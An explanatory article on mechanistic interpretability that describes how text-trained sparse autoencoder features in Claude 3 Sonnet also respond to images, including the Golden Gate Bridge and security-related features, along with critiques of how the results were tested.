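# Features in Claude and similar models that respond to both text and images

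## Features, dictionaries and how an image enters a language model

Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, which accept images as well as text. These models represent each piece of input as a long list of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal numbers produce its output, look for patterns in those lists that correspond to recognisable concepts, and call these patterns features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet using only text. Some of these features were also active on images. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on pictures of the bridge. Understanding why this was surprising, and how it could happen, requires knowing what a feature is, how researchers extract one, and how a language model represents a picture.

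### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of *D* numbers, where *D* is the same for every token. A sentence of twelve tokens becomes twelve vectors, one for each position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model), and the model uses the resulting vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

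Claude and its competitors are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, for instance from a name to a pronoun that refers to it. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each one computes something from the vector and adds the result back. In symbols, for position *p* and layer *ℓ*:

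$$\mathbf{h}^{\ell}_p = \mathbf{h}^{\ell-1}_p + \mathbf{a}^{\ell}_p + \mathbf{m}^{\ell}_p$$

Here **h** is the running vector (the residual stream), **a** is the attention output and **m** is the MLP output. At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. We use "activation" to mean the vector the model computes at one position and one layer.

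Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every layer's weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 500th number in the vector, to mean anything by itself. If the residual stream represents concepts, the natural place to look for them is in directions, which are weighted combinations of many coordinates.

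### How an image becomes positions in the sequence

A picture has no tokens, so a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as well as text) must convert it into vectors some other way. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small trained adapter converts those vectors into the format the language model uses.

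The steps are simple in the model they studied. The image encoder, BEIT, divides a picture into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and produces a vector for each of the 196 patches. A single linear layer, trained on pictures with captions, multiplies each vector by a matrix of weights. The result is a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as a token vector in the text model, GPT-J. The 196 new vectors fill 196 positions in GPT-J's sequence, and GPT-J continues the sequence with a caption. Positions that hold part of a picture instead of a piece of text are called image positions.

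From then on, the language model applies the same weights to image and text positions. Each image position has a residual stream of length *D*, each layer adds to it, and attention carries information from the image positions to the words that come after them. A tool that takes a vector of length *D* from some middle layer will run on either kind of position, but that does not guarantee that its output is meaningful for an image.

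Designs differ in how much of the combined system has been trained on images. In the system just described, GPT-J had learned only from text, and its weights stayed frozen while the linear layer was trained. The image encoder, BEIT, had learned only from images. Other systems use CLIP as the image encoder, which OpenAI trained on images with their captions. CLIP is also the precedent for the findings on Claude. Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 that single neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to the same concept as a photograph, a drawing and a written word. However, the written word reached those neurons as pixels, and CLIP had learned from images and language together from the start.

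Anthropic has not published how Claude turns an image into vectors. Templeton and colleagues describe Claude 3 Sonnet as proprietary and withhold even its size. They did run a tool built for text activations on what they call image activations, so vectors of the length that tool accepts must carry image content at the layer they studied. This fits the common design but doesn't show which image encoder Claude has, how many positions an image takes up, or when in its training the language model first received images. That timing matters most for explaining the result, because a model trained for a long time on images and text together has had more opportunity to represent them alike.

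### Why researchers look for directions

The linear representation hypothesis says that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. The classic evidence comes from word vectors. The vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists this alongside a second kind of evidence, the linear probe, which estimates whether a concept is present from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. If the hypothesis is right, an activation lies some distance along each of thousands of directions at once, and the distance along a direction gives the strength of the concept. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows in a simplified mathematical model that next-token prediction and gradient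 descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) together promote this arrangement, and it confirms some of the model's predictions on LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. There was an apparent counterexample when Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found no directions for "black piece here" and "white piece here", but Nanda later found directions for "current player's piece" and "opponent's piece". This result counts in favour of the hypothesis, but it also shows how easily a researcher can miss a direction by looking for the wrong concept. It is also not always clear what the hypothesis claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

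A space of *D* dimensions has room for only *D* directions at right angles to one another, and a language model can surely use more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get around this limit by using directions that are almost at right angles, of which a high-dimensional space has a great many. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in small networks that they trained on synthetic data. When one feature is active, it also registers faintly along the directions of others, which is called interference. This interference seldom adds up to much as long as features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time. Superposition would explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language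 model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Templeton and colleagues rely on both hypotheses, but they regard features and superposition as a useful theory that has had little testing. They also think it plausible that some features are shapes of several dimensions instead of single directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the task is to recover the set from examples of such sums. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning. It requires finding millions of unknown strengths from a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which is possible only by assuming sparsity, meaning that almost all the strengths are zero. Solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable, so Bricken and colleagues used an approximate method, the sparse autoencoder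 (SAE). They chose it partly because it can handle very large quantities of data, and partly because it resembles the model's own MLP layers. A more powerful method might extract features that the model cannot use.

An SAE is a network of two layers, which researchers train separately on activations that they have recorded from the language model. Templeton and colleagues first rescale the activations by a constant, so that their average squared length is *D*. The first layer, the encoder, then takes an activation **x** and computes a strength for each feature *i*:

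$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

**W**<sup>enc</sup> is a matrix of learned weights with one row for each feature, and the dot product measures how far **x** extends along row *i*. *b*<sub>i</sub><sup>enc</sup> is a learned bias. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A negative bias works as a threshold. With a bias of −2.5, a dot product of 3 gives a strength of 0.5, and a dot product of 2 gives zero. A feature is active when its strength is above zero.

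The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

The dictionary has *F* features. The vectors **d**<sub>1</sub> to **d**<sub>F</sub>, each of length *D*, are the columns of the decoder's learned weight matrix, and **d**<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i* in activation space. The vector **c** is a learned bias, the same for every input. The rebuilt activation is **x̂**, and the reconstruction error is **x** − **x̂**.

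Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = \mathrm{mean}\Big(\,|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_1| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)\Big)$$

The mean runs over all the training activations **x**, and the upright bars denote the ordinary length of a vector. The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and so drives most strengths to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms; Templeton and colleagues used 5. The penalty includes the length of the decoder column because training could otherwise halve every strength and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. For the same reason, Templeton and colleagues multiply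 *f*<sub>i</sub> by the length of its column when they report how strongly a feature is active.

Two properties of these equations matter for images. First, the encoder is a fixed calculation on a vector of length *D*, with no term for the vector's source, so it computes feature strengths for image activations the same way as for text activations. Second, each feature has two vectors, which can differ. The encoder row determines when the feature is active, and the decoder column determines how the residual stream changes when a researcher clamps the feature (fixes its strength at a chosen value).

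The L1 penalty has a known defect called shrinkage. Because it penalizes strength, active features come out systematically too weak. Anthropic later compared it with two alternatives, the Gated SAE and the TopK SAE (which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and drops the rest), and found both clearly better at rebuilding activations from few features. According to Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation for a software library, Anthropic uses another variety, JumpReLU, which Google also used for Gemma Scope, its public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma models. The Claude 3 Sonnet results predate these changes.

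### The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of up to 131,072 features from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Eight months later, the same team reported on the fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic was then offering to customers. They took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layers, so training the dictionaries took less compute. It also adds up the contributions of all earlier layers, which they hoped would reduce the difficulty that arises when a model spreads one feature over several layers.

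They trained three dictionaries on this one layer. A feature counts as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Live features (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary is thus much smaller than its name suggests. The dead features seem to result from a problem with training at this scale. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published the month before, reported under 1% dead features with the training recipe the team was then using, and Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number again.

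In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. This is a tiny fraction of the total, but more than the 20 to 100 that Burget (2024) recalls as the usual rule of thumb in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*. The active features accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The rest, up to 35%, was reconstruction error, which no feature describes.

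Larger dictionaries have features for narrower and rarer concepts. One feature for San Francisco in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two narrower ones in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, so rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. Even the 34M dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough. The absence of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, whether the concept is pictured or written.

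The training data was all text, similar to part of what Anthropic had used to pretrain the model. It included no images and no text in the chat format, which labels the turns of a human and an assistant. Anthropic fine-tunes Claude on text in this format, and people normally use Claude in it. Templeton and colleagues list both omissions as limitations and say they would like to include data closer to what Claude handles in use.

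## What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet and how it tested it

The team built two tools to study how these text-trained dictionaries respond to images. One finds the images on which a given feature is most active, and the other lists the features that are active on a given image. Templeton and colleagues single out six features that are active on both images and text. Each feature's label gives its dictionary and number, so 1M/3 is feature number 3 in the 1M dictionary.

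| Feature | Label | Text on which it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 34M/31164353 | References to the bridge |
| Brain sciences | 34M/9493533 | Neuroscience books and courses, cognitive science, psychology, related philosophy |
| Tourist attractions | 1M/887839 | The Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa, the Golden Gate Bridge, the Sistine Chapel |
| Transit infrastructure | 1M/3 | Trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges, wormholes |
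| Unsafe code | 1M/570621 | Security vulnerabilities |
| Backdoors | 34M/1385669 | Discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system |

The team chose the first four because their interpretations are straightforward, which makes automated scoring more reliable. They warn that these four are not representative of the dictionaries as a whole. The last two come from a search for features that might be relevant to safety.

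### Places, vehicles and a field of study

The bridge feature is the simplest case because it concerns a single object. On text, its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include references to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. Anthropic's announcement of the research shows the feature on text in six languages and on one image. Pictures of the bridge do not normally include its name, so if the feature is active on such a picture, Claude 3 Sonnet has recognised the bridge, or at least something distinctive about it, by the middle layer.

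The tourist attractions feature covers places that look nothing alike, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel, but that people travel to see. If it responded to pictures of several such places, it would be hard to explain the response by the shape of any one object. Other visual similarities could still explain it, because holiday photographs share wide views, blue skies and crowds.

The text examples for the transit feature include wormholes as well as trains and ferries, which suggests that the concept is broader than vehicles and roads. Templeton and colleagues also found the feature weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The common element may be passage from one side of something to the other. A picture of a train would fit this broad concept and the narrow concept of a train equally well.

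The brain sciences feature is even harder to test with images, because a picture can show a brain but can't easily distinguish the organ from the academic study of it. On text, the feature is active on books and courses about the brain. A response to an image would show that Claude 3 Sonnet connects the picture with the subject, but not that the feature means exactly the same thing in both cases.

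Templeton and colleagues report that all four features are active on "relevant images" and show examples of images that activate them weakly and strongly. This would suggest that such responses are common if the team had picked the features without looking at images first, but they don't say whether they looked.

### Hidden cameras and bypassed security

The two security features are more surprising, because their images have little to do with the text they were named for. The unsafe code feature is active on images of people bypassing security measures. The backdoor feature is active on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (devices or programs that secretly record what someone types) and jewelry with a hidden USB drive.

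Templeton and colleagues found the unsafe code feature by fitting a linear classifier to a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. The classifier is a formula that separates the two groups by a weighted sum of feature strengths. They then looked for the features that best told the groups apart. This procedure did not favour features that respond to images, so the feature's response to images is a fairer test than it would be if the team had found the feature by searching through images.

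It also suggests that "unsafe code" is too narrow a name. Getting past a security barrier involves no code, and a necklace with a USB drive inside it is not a software backdoor. Both features may represent something more general, such as the defeat of a protection in one case and a concealed function in the other. One could check this without images by writing descriptions of hidden cameras and of people climbing past security gates, and seeing whether the same features are active. If they were, the features would already have the broader meaning in text, and the images would only have made it easier to notice. Templeton and colleagues report no such comparison.

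The 1M dictionary has two other features whose descriptions seem to fit a hidden camera better than "backdoors in code" does. The paper describes one as spying on someone without their knowledge and the other as obtaining information by surreptitious observation. It does not report whether either feature is active on the hidden-camera images, so it is unclear how much of Claude 3 Sonnet's representation of a hidden camera the backdoor feature accounts for.

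A separate problem is that an advertisement for a keylogger probably has words printed on it, which Claude can read. The feature could be responding to the product's name, much as it responds to a written discussion of backdoors. This would still be a response to an image, but it would not show that the feature responds to pictured objects. A picture of jewelry with a hidden USB drive is better evidence if it has no caption.

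The paper describes a third feature in the same group, 1M/1013764, which is active on errors in code. It responds to a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. Templeton and colleagues describe image responses for only the other two features, and do not say whether they tested this one on images.

Features used to check a model's safety must keep their meaning on inputs unlike those the dictionary was trained on. Templeton and colleagues cite two observations as reasons for optimism, though they call both very preliminary. One is that features respond to images, even though image activations are "dramatically off-distribution" for a dictionary trained on text. The other is that the vulnerability feature is active both on abstract discussions of security flaws and on actual flawed code. If this pattern is general, a dictionary trained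 on discussions of a danger might also respond to particular instances of it.

### How the team chose the images

Templeton and colleagues state that they chose the image examples by hand, mostly from the free media library Wikimedia Commons, rather than sampling them at random.

Anthropic took its text examples from The Pile (without its "books3" portion) and Common Crawl, two large public collections that researchers often use. For each feature, it collected the passages that activated the feature most strongly. The text examples, unlike the image examples, also include random samples from a series of bands between zero and the maximum strength, so a reader can check whether a feature's name still fits text on which it is only weakly active.

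Suppose a collection of 10,000 pictures includes 20 of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the bridge feature is active on all 20 and on 180 others. Its sensitivity, the share of bridge pictures on which it is active, would be 100%. Its specificity, the share of its active pictures that show the bridge, would be only 10%. If the bridge pictures also produced the highest strengths, a display of the ten strongest images would include only bridge pictures and none of the other 180. Strong examples therefore establish that the feature responds to the bridge, but not how sensitive or specific it is.

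The tool that finds images for a feature can return only images from the collection it searches. A collection with many famous landmarks and few ordinary bridges would make the bridge feature look more selective than it is. Hand-picked pictures are also likely to be clear and centered on the subject, so they don't show whether the feature would be active on a distant bridge in fog or one in the corner of a family photograph.

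Anthropic has stated this conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. The paper's introduction says that "many features" respond to the same concept in text and images. The abstract of the version that appeared in 2026 calls the resulting features multilingual and multimodal, without "many". The announcement goes further. After listing features for San Francisco, Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology and function calls in programming, it says that "these features" respond to images of an entity as well as to its name. The evidence given with this sentence is the bridge feature and its one image. The claim is also hard to apply to function calls, because the only obvious image of one is a picture of written code.

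### From a picture to its features

In the examples so far, Templeton and colleagues started with a feature and looked for images. They also started with an image and looked for features, which produced the most informative image result in the paper.

For text, the team usually supplied a prompt related to a concept and inspected the features that were most strongly active on a particular token. This often turned up features for punctuation, syntax or individual words instead of the concept. To remove these, the team used several prompts about the concept and kept only the features that were active on all of them. They often also discarded features that were active on "negative" prompts about something else.

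Negative examples mattered especially for images. The team found a set of features that were often strongly active on many images whatever the images showed, and these crowded the top of the list. They took a picture of Taylor Swift as the negative example for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The filter keeps the following set of features:

$$\{\, i : f_i(\text{bridge picture}) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ f_i(\text{Swift picture}) = 0 \,\}$$

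They then ranked the remaining features by how strongly they responded to the bridge picture, and the bridge feature came first. The table below compares this result with the ranking for the word "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge".

| Rank | On the word "Bridge" | On the picture, after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Golden Gate Bridge (34M/31164353) | Golden Gate Bridge (34M/31164353) |
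| 2 | The word "bridge" in several languages | San Francisco: places, things and phone numbers (34M/25347244) |
| 3 | Words in phrases with "Golden Gate" | San Francisco: places, things and phone numbers (34M/23363748) |
| 4 | "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, across languages | Landmarks and nature trails (34M/7417800) |
| 5 | Names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square | (the paper lists only four) |

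The same feature, out of more than 33 million in the dictionary, tops both lists. The team started with the picture, and the feature ranked first after one simple filter. Because they did not have to look for an image that suited the feature, this result is much harder to dismiss as careful selection than a gallery of matching images would be, although it is still a single picture.

The second- and third-ranked features for the picture are also active on San Francisco phone numbers in text. The likely link is the city, since a phone number and a photograph of a bridge have no visual property in common. By the middle layer, Claude 3 Sonnet seems to have gone from the bridge's appearance to its location. The features for individual words, which rank second to fourth for the phrase, are absent from the top four for the picture. This makes sense if the picture evokes the bridge and its location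 but no particular word.

However, these four features are not fully independent evidence. Templeton and colleagues measured how close features are by cosine similarity, which compares the angles of their directions. They found that features near the bridge feature concern related places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, while features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away. Close directions interfere with each other more, so a strong response from the bridge feature could also activate some of its neighbours.

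The filter removes every feature that is active on the picture of Swift, including any that carry real information about both pictures, such as a feature for outdoor scenes if she was outdoors. Templeton and colleagues do not say how many features it removed or where the bridge feature ranked before they applied it. They also do not say how they combined each feature's strengths across an image's many positions into one number for ranking, such as by taking the average or the maximum.

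A pop singer is also an easy contrast for a bridge, because the filter would keep features for bridges in general, red structures, coastlines and fog. A picture of another red suspension bridge would have been a harder test of whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature distinguishes that bridge from others that look like it. The text results give some reason to check this, since the feature is weakly active on text about similar bridges.

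### Scoring specificity with Claude 3 Opus

For text, Templeton and colleagues gave examples and also tried to measure how specific the features were. Bricken and colleagues, in their earlier study of a one-layer model, had concentrated on features for tokens that a program can easily identify, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. A program cannot so easily tell whether a passage is about a tourist attraction, so Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, to judge the text.

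They took roughly 1,000 activations of each of the first four features from the data that had trained the dictionary. For each one, Claude 3 Opus received a passage with the active text highlighted and a proposed description of the feature. It rated how well the two matched on the following scale, which Templeton and colleagues set out in full:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature is irrelevant to the whole passage |
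| 1 | It relates to the passage, but only vaguely or at some distance from the highlighted text |
| 2 | It relates loosely to the highlighted text, or to the text nearby |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The team then plotted how often each score occurred at each level of activation. Claude 3 Opus rated passages with strong activations as highly consistent with the descriptions, and gave lower scores when activations were weaker. The team also checked a number of the ratings by hand to make sure they were correct. This check matters because Anthropic had both written the descriptions and built the model that was judging them.

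These four features were chosen for their clarity. To test whether features in general are interpretable, Templeton and colleagues randomly selected 100 features and 100 MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each from examples, then used the explanation to predict activations on held-out text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features on average. Random features also scored significantly higher than neurons from the preceding layer on the 0-to-3 scale. Random selection makes these results more general than those for the four chosen features, but they show only that features are more interpretable than neurons, which are often very hard to interpret.

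The paper scores specificity only on text, and the scale would need changes before anyone could use it on images. Each rating depends on a highlighted stretch of text, whereas an image fills positions that may correspond to patches of the picture. Activity on a patch of sky next to a bridge might count as a near miss, or attention might already have moved information about the bridge to that position. It would be simpler for a judge to rate the whole picture, but the team would then need a large sample of images on which the feature is active, including those where it is only weakly active. The hand-curated collection does not supply one.

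### Checking sensitivity in six languages

A feature could be very specific and still miss most instances of its concept. Templeton and colleagues say that sensitivity, the share of those instances a feature responds to, was harder to measure. Measuring it for the Golden Gate Bridge feature requires a fair sample of text about the bridge, and any method of generating that text may favour certain ways of writing about it. Many features may also represent something narrower than their visible examples suggest. Such a feature would appear insensitive because its description was too broad.

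In what it called a basic check, Anthropic tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It removed any English in parentheses, since the English name alone might have activated the feature. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average strength of all the features.

The result is impressive for what it covers. The bridge's Russian and Chinese names share no letters with each other or with English, so the feature cannot depend on a particular string of characters. The ranking also needed no negative example to filter out other features. But the check covered only one feature and six sentences, and an encyclopedia's opening sentence states its subject very plainly. The check shows that the feature is active on clear descriptions, but not how often it is active on passing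 or indirect ones.

A comparable test for images would use a varied set of bridge photographs and report the bridge feature's rank on each before any filtering. Templeton and colleagues report the ranking for only one photograph, after filtering. The Claude 3 Sonnet results therefore don't show how often features respond to pictures of their concepts.

### Is it really a Golden Gate Bridge feature?

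Within two weeks of publication, AIZI (2024) objected to the feature's low specificity at low strengths. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepted that the feature corresponds to the bridge when it is very active, but most of its activity is weak. AIZI estimated by eye from the published graph that strong activations make up less than 10% of the total, and perhaps only 1%. Claude 3 Opus rated the bridge as irrelevant to a typical passage where the feature is active. A name taken from the strongest examples would then describe a small minority of cases.

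The way the team displayed examples makes this harder to notice. They divided the range from zero to the maximum strength into bands of equal width and sampled from each. If the lowest band holds 90% of a feature's activations, it still gets no more space than a band near the top that holds very few, so readers see far more strong examples than a random selection would contain. To fix this, AIZI proposed printing each band's share of the activations beside it.

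In the paper, Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible causes of weak activations. Activation strength might reflect how confident the model is that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept, in which case weak activity on other San Francisco landmarks would be reasonable. The sparse autoencoder might separate features imperfectly, or features might interfere with one another. The description of the feature might also be slightly wrong, and the error might show mainly at low strengths.

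Anthropic's main reply is that very weak activations probably mean little. Its researchers had observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. They also argue that the largest activations, which scored well, affect the model's behavior most.

This reply works for someone who wants to know what a feature does when it is strongly active, since they can reasonably ignore the weak cases. It is less helpful to someone who wants to use a feature as a detector. AIZI gives the example of shutting down an AI system whenever its code error feature is active too often. Because the feature is also active on many things besides errors, a low threshold would produce false alarms, and a high one would miss some real errors. Anyone who hoped to detect pictures of hidden cameras with the backdoor feature would face the same choice,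 and would need to know how often and how strongly the feature is active on ordinary pictures.

AIZI suggested tests that would settle part of the dispute about text. One is to search a large collection for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and record the feature's strength each time. Another is to count how often any feature exceeds half its maximum strength. Both would take few resources and replace estimates made by eye with measurements.

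Another objection is that dictionaries of different sizes may contain different features. AIZI compared the safety-relevant features that the paper lists from the 1M and 34M dictionaries, and found that only 7 of the 22 from the smaller dictionary had a counterpart in the larger one. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the paper lists only a selection of each dictionary's features. The concern also applies to the six features that respond to images, three of which come from each dictionary. For example, the paper does not report whether the transit feature has an equivalent in the larger dictionary that responds to the same pictures.

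For images, the argument about weak activations depends on how strongly a picture activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues show images at both ends of the scale for the first four features. Applying the text scores to images, and treating a high strength as reliable evidence of the concept, assumes that a given strength means the same for an image as for a passage of text. That assumption can fail, because the features that the Taylor Swift filter removed were often strongly active on pictures regardless of what they showed.

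## How a dictionary trained on text can respond to an image

A dictionary trained on text can process an image activation, but whether the result makes sense depends on how closely that activation resembles the text activations the dictionary learned from. A concept may be weaker along a feature's direction when it comes from an image than when it comes from text. Image activations as a group may also lie in a different region of activation space from text activations.

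### The modality offset

To measure that difference in region, take the average of many image activations at one layer and subtract the average of many text activations at the same layer. The result is a vector, the modality offset **o**. A simplified description of the two kinds of activation is then:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}} = s\,\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{r} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{x}_{\text{image}} = s'\,\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{o} + \mathbf{r}'$$

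Here **v** is the direction of a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and *s* and *s′* are its strengths in a passage and in a picture. The vectors **r** and **r′** hold the rest of each activation, such as the syntax of the sentence or the sky in the photograph. Write **w**<sub>i</sub> for the encoder row of feature *i* and *b*<sub>i</sub> for its bias. For the image, the encoder computes:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}_{\text{image}}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s'\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}) + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{o} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}' + b_i\big)$$

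The feature is active when the three dot products add up to more than −*b*<sub>i</sub>. Training set that threshold for text, which has no offset.

Suppose the bias is −2, the concept contributes 10 in text and 5 in an image, and the rest of the activation contributes nothing. The feature's response to an image then depends on the offset's projection, **w**<sub>i</sub> · **o**.

| Input | Concept | Offset | Bias | Sum | Feature strength |
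|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the bridge | 10 | none | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| Picture of the bridge | 5 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Picture of something else | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Picture of the bridge | 5 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Picture of something else | 0 | −4 | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| Picture of the bridge | 5 | +4 | −2 | 7 | 7 |
| Picture of something else | 0 | +4 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

With no offset, the feature still activates on the picture, but at 3 instead of 8. The concept might contribute less because the bridge is small or half hidden, or it might be as strong as in text but point in a somewhat different direction. If the encoder row points in the text direction and the picture's direction is 60 degrees away, the cosine is 0.5 and the concept contributes 10 × 0.5 = 5.

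With an offset projection of −4, the sums for the two pictures are −1 and −6. They still differ, but ReLU turns both into zero, so anyone who looked only at feature strengths would wrongly conclude that the model had not connected the picture to the bridge.

A projection of +4 makes the feature seem to work better on images than it does. Its strength is 7 on a picture of the bridge, close to the 8 it has on text, but it is also 2 on every other picture. In effect, the offset gives the feature a different bias for images, +2 here and −6 in the other case. A given strength therefore means the same for a picture as for text only if the offset's projection is close to zero.

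The offset's projection onto a feature's encoder row may well be close to zero for most features, because in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly all directions are almost at right angles to any fixed vector. If encoder rows had length one and pointed in random directions, the typical projection would be the offset's length divided by √*D*, or one sixty-fourth of that length when *D* is 4,096. Among 12 million such features, however, about 400 would have a positive projection more than four times the typical size. Real encoder rows are not random, so these numbers only illustrate how one offset could have little effect on most of a dictionary and still activate a few hundred features on almost every picture.

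*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives some evidence of a gap of this kind inside language models. The paper started with dictionaries for a text-only language model and continued training them on activations from the vision-language model built on it, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. In the early layers, the dictionaries' directions rotated more when the training included image positions than when it used text positions alone. The paper attributes this to a gap between the vectors that the image adapter produces and the directions that the language model's residual stream normally uses. A rotation is a more serious difference than an offset because it changes the concept directions themselves, while an offset only moves every image activation by the same amount. The equation above may therefore be too simple for early layers.

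### Features that are active on almost every picture

The offset plausibly explains the "content-nonspecific" features that Templeton and colleagues found strongly active on many images. A feature whose offset projection exceeds its threshold will be active on an average picture, whatever it shows. In the example, this is the feature that reads 2 on pictures of something else.

Some of these features may instead represent something that pictures have in common. For example, a feature for captions, photographs or illustrations in text could plausibly be active on every image for this reason. The text examples could help to distinguish the two cases. If a feature is active on passages about photographs, its response to pictures is probably meaningful, but if the passages have nothing to do with pictures, the offset is the more likely cause.

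Subtracting a contrast image removes the offset's contribution. In the example, 7 on the bridge picture minus 2 on another picture leaves 5, which is what the concept contributed. The bias and the offset cancel because they are the same for both pictures. Anthropic's Taylor Swift filter was cruder and would have discarded the feature in this example, although the feature responds to the bridge. The real bridge feature passed the filter, so an offset common to all pictures can't have activated it by itself.

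Neither method helps when the offset's projection is −4, because the strengths are already zero. The correction has to come before the encoder, where subtracting **o** from the image activation brings the feature back to 3. This requires a good estimate of **o**, which depends on the pictures used to compute it. If most of them are outdoor photographs, their average includes sky and daylight, and subtracting it will also weaken the features for those.

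### Three explanations for a match

The arithmetic shows when a feature will be active on a picture, but it doesn't explain why the picture's activation has a component along the concept's direction. One possible explanation is that the model uses the same direction for the bridge whether it is given a picture or a description. This is the most interesting possibility because the feature would then represent the bridge itself.

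Another possible explanation is that earlier layers recognise the bridge and write into the residual stream roughly what they would have written after reading "Golden Gate Bridge". By the middle layer, the activations at the image position would resemble those at a text position, so a dictionary trained on text would work on them as it does on text. The feature would still be a useful sign of what the picture shows, but we would learn little from it about how the model represents visual information before that point.

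The match could also come from something that merely accompanies the bridge. A photograph may include a sign, a caption or a watermark, which the model can read. Red paint, fog and a bay also appear with this bridge in both pictures and travel writing, and the feature might respond to that combination.

The following table lists the response to expect from the bridge feature under each explanation.

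| Test | One shared direction | Internal naming | Writing or scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with all writing removed | Active | Active | Inactive, if writing caused the match |
| Similar bridge in a similar setting | As weak as on text about that bridge | Strong only if the model mistakes it for the Golden Gate | Strong, if scenery caused the match |
| Line drawing on a blank background | Active | Active if the model can name it | Inactive |
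| Dictionaries at several layers | Active before the model has settled on a name | Active only from the layer where the name appears | Active wherever the model represents the writing or the scenery |

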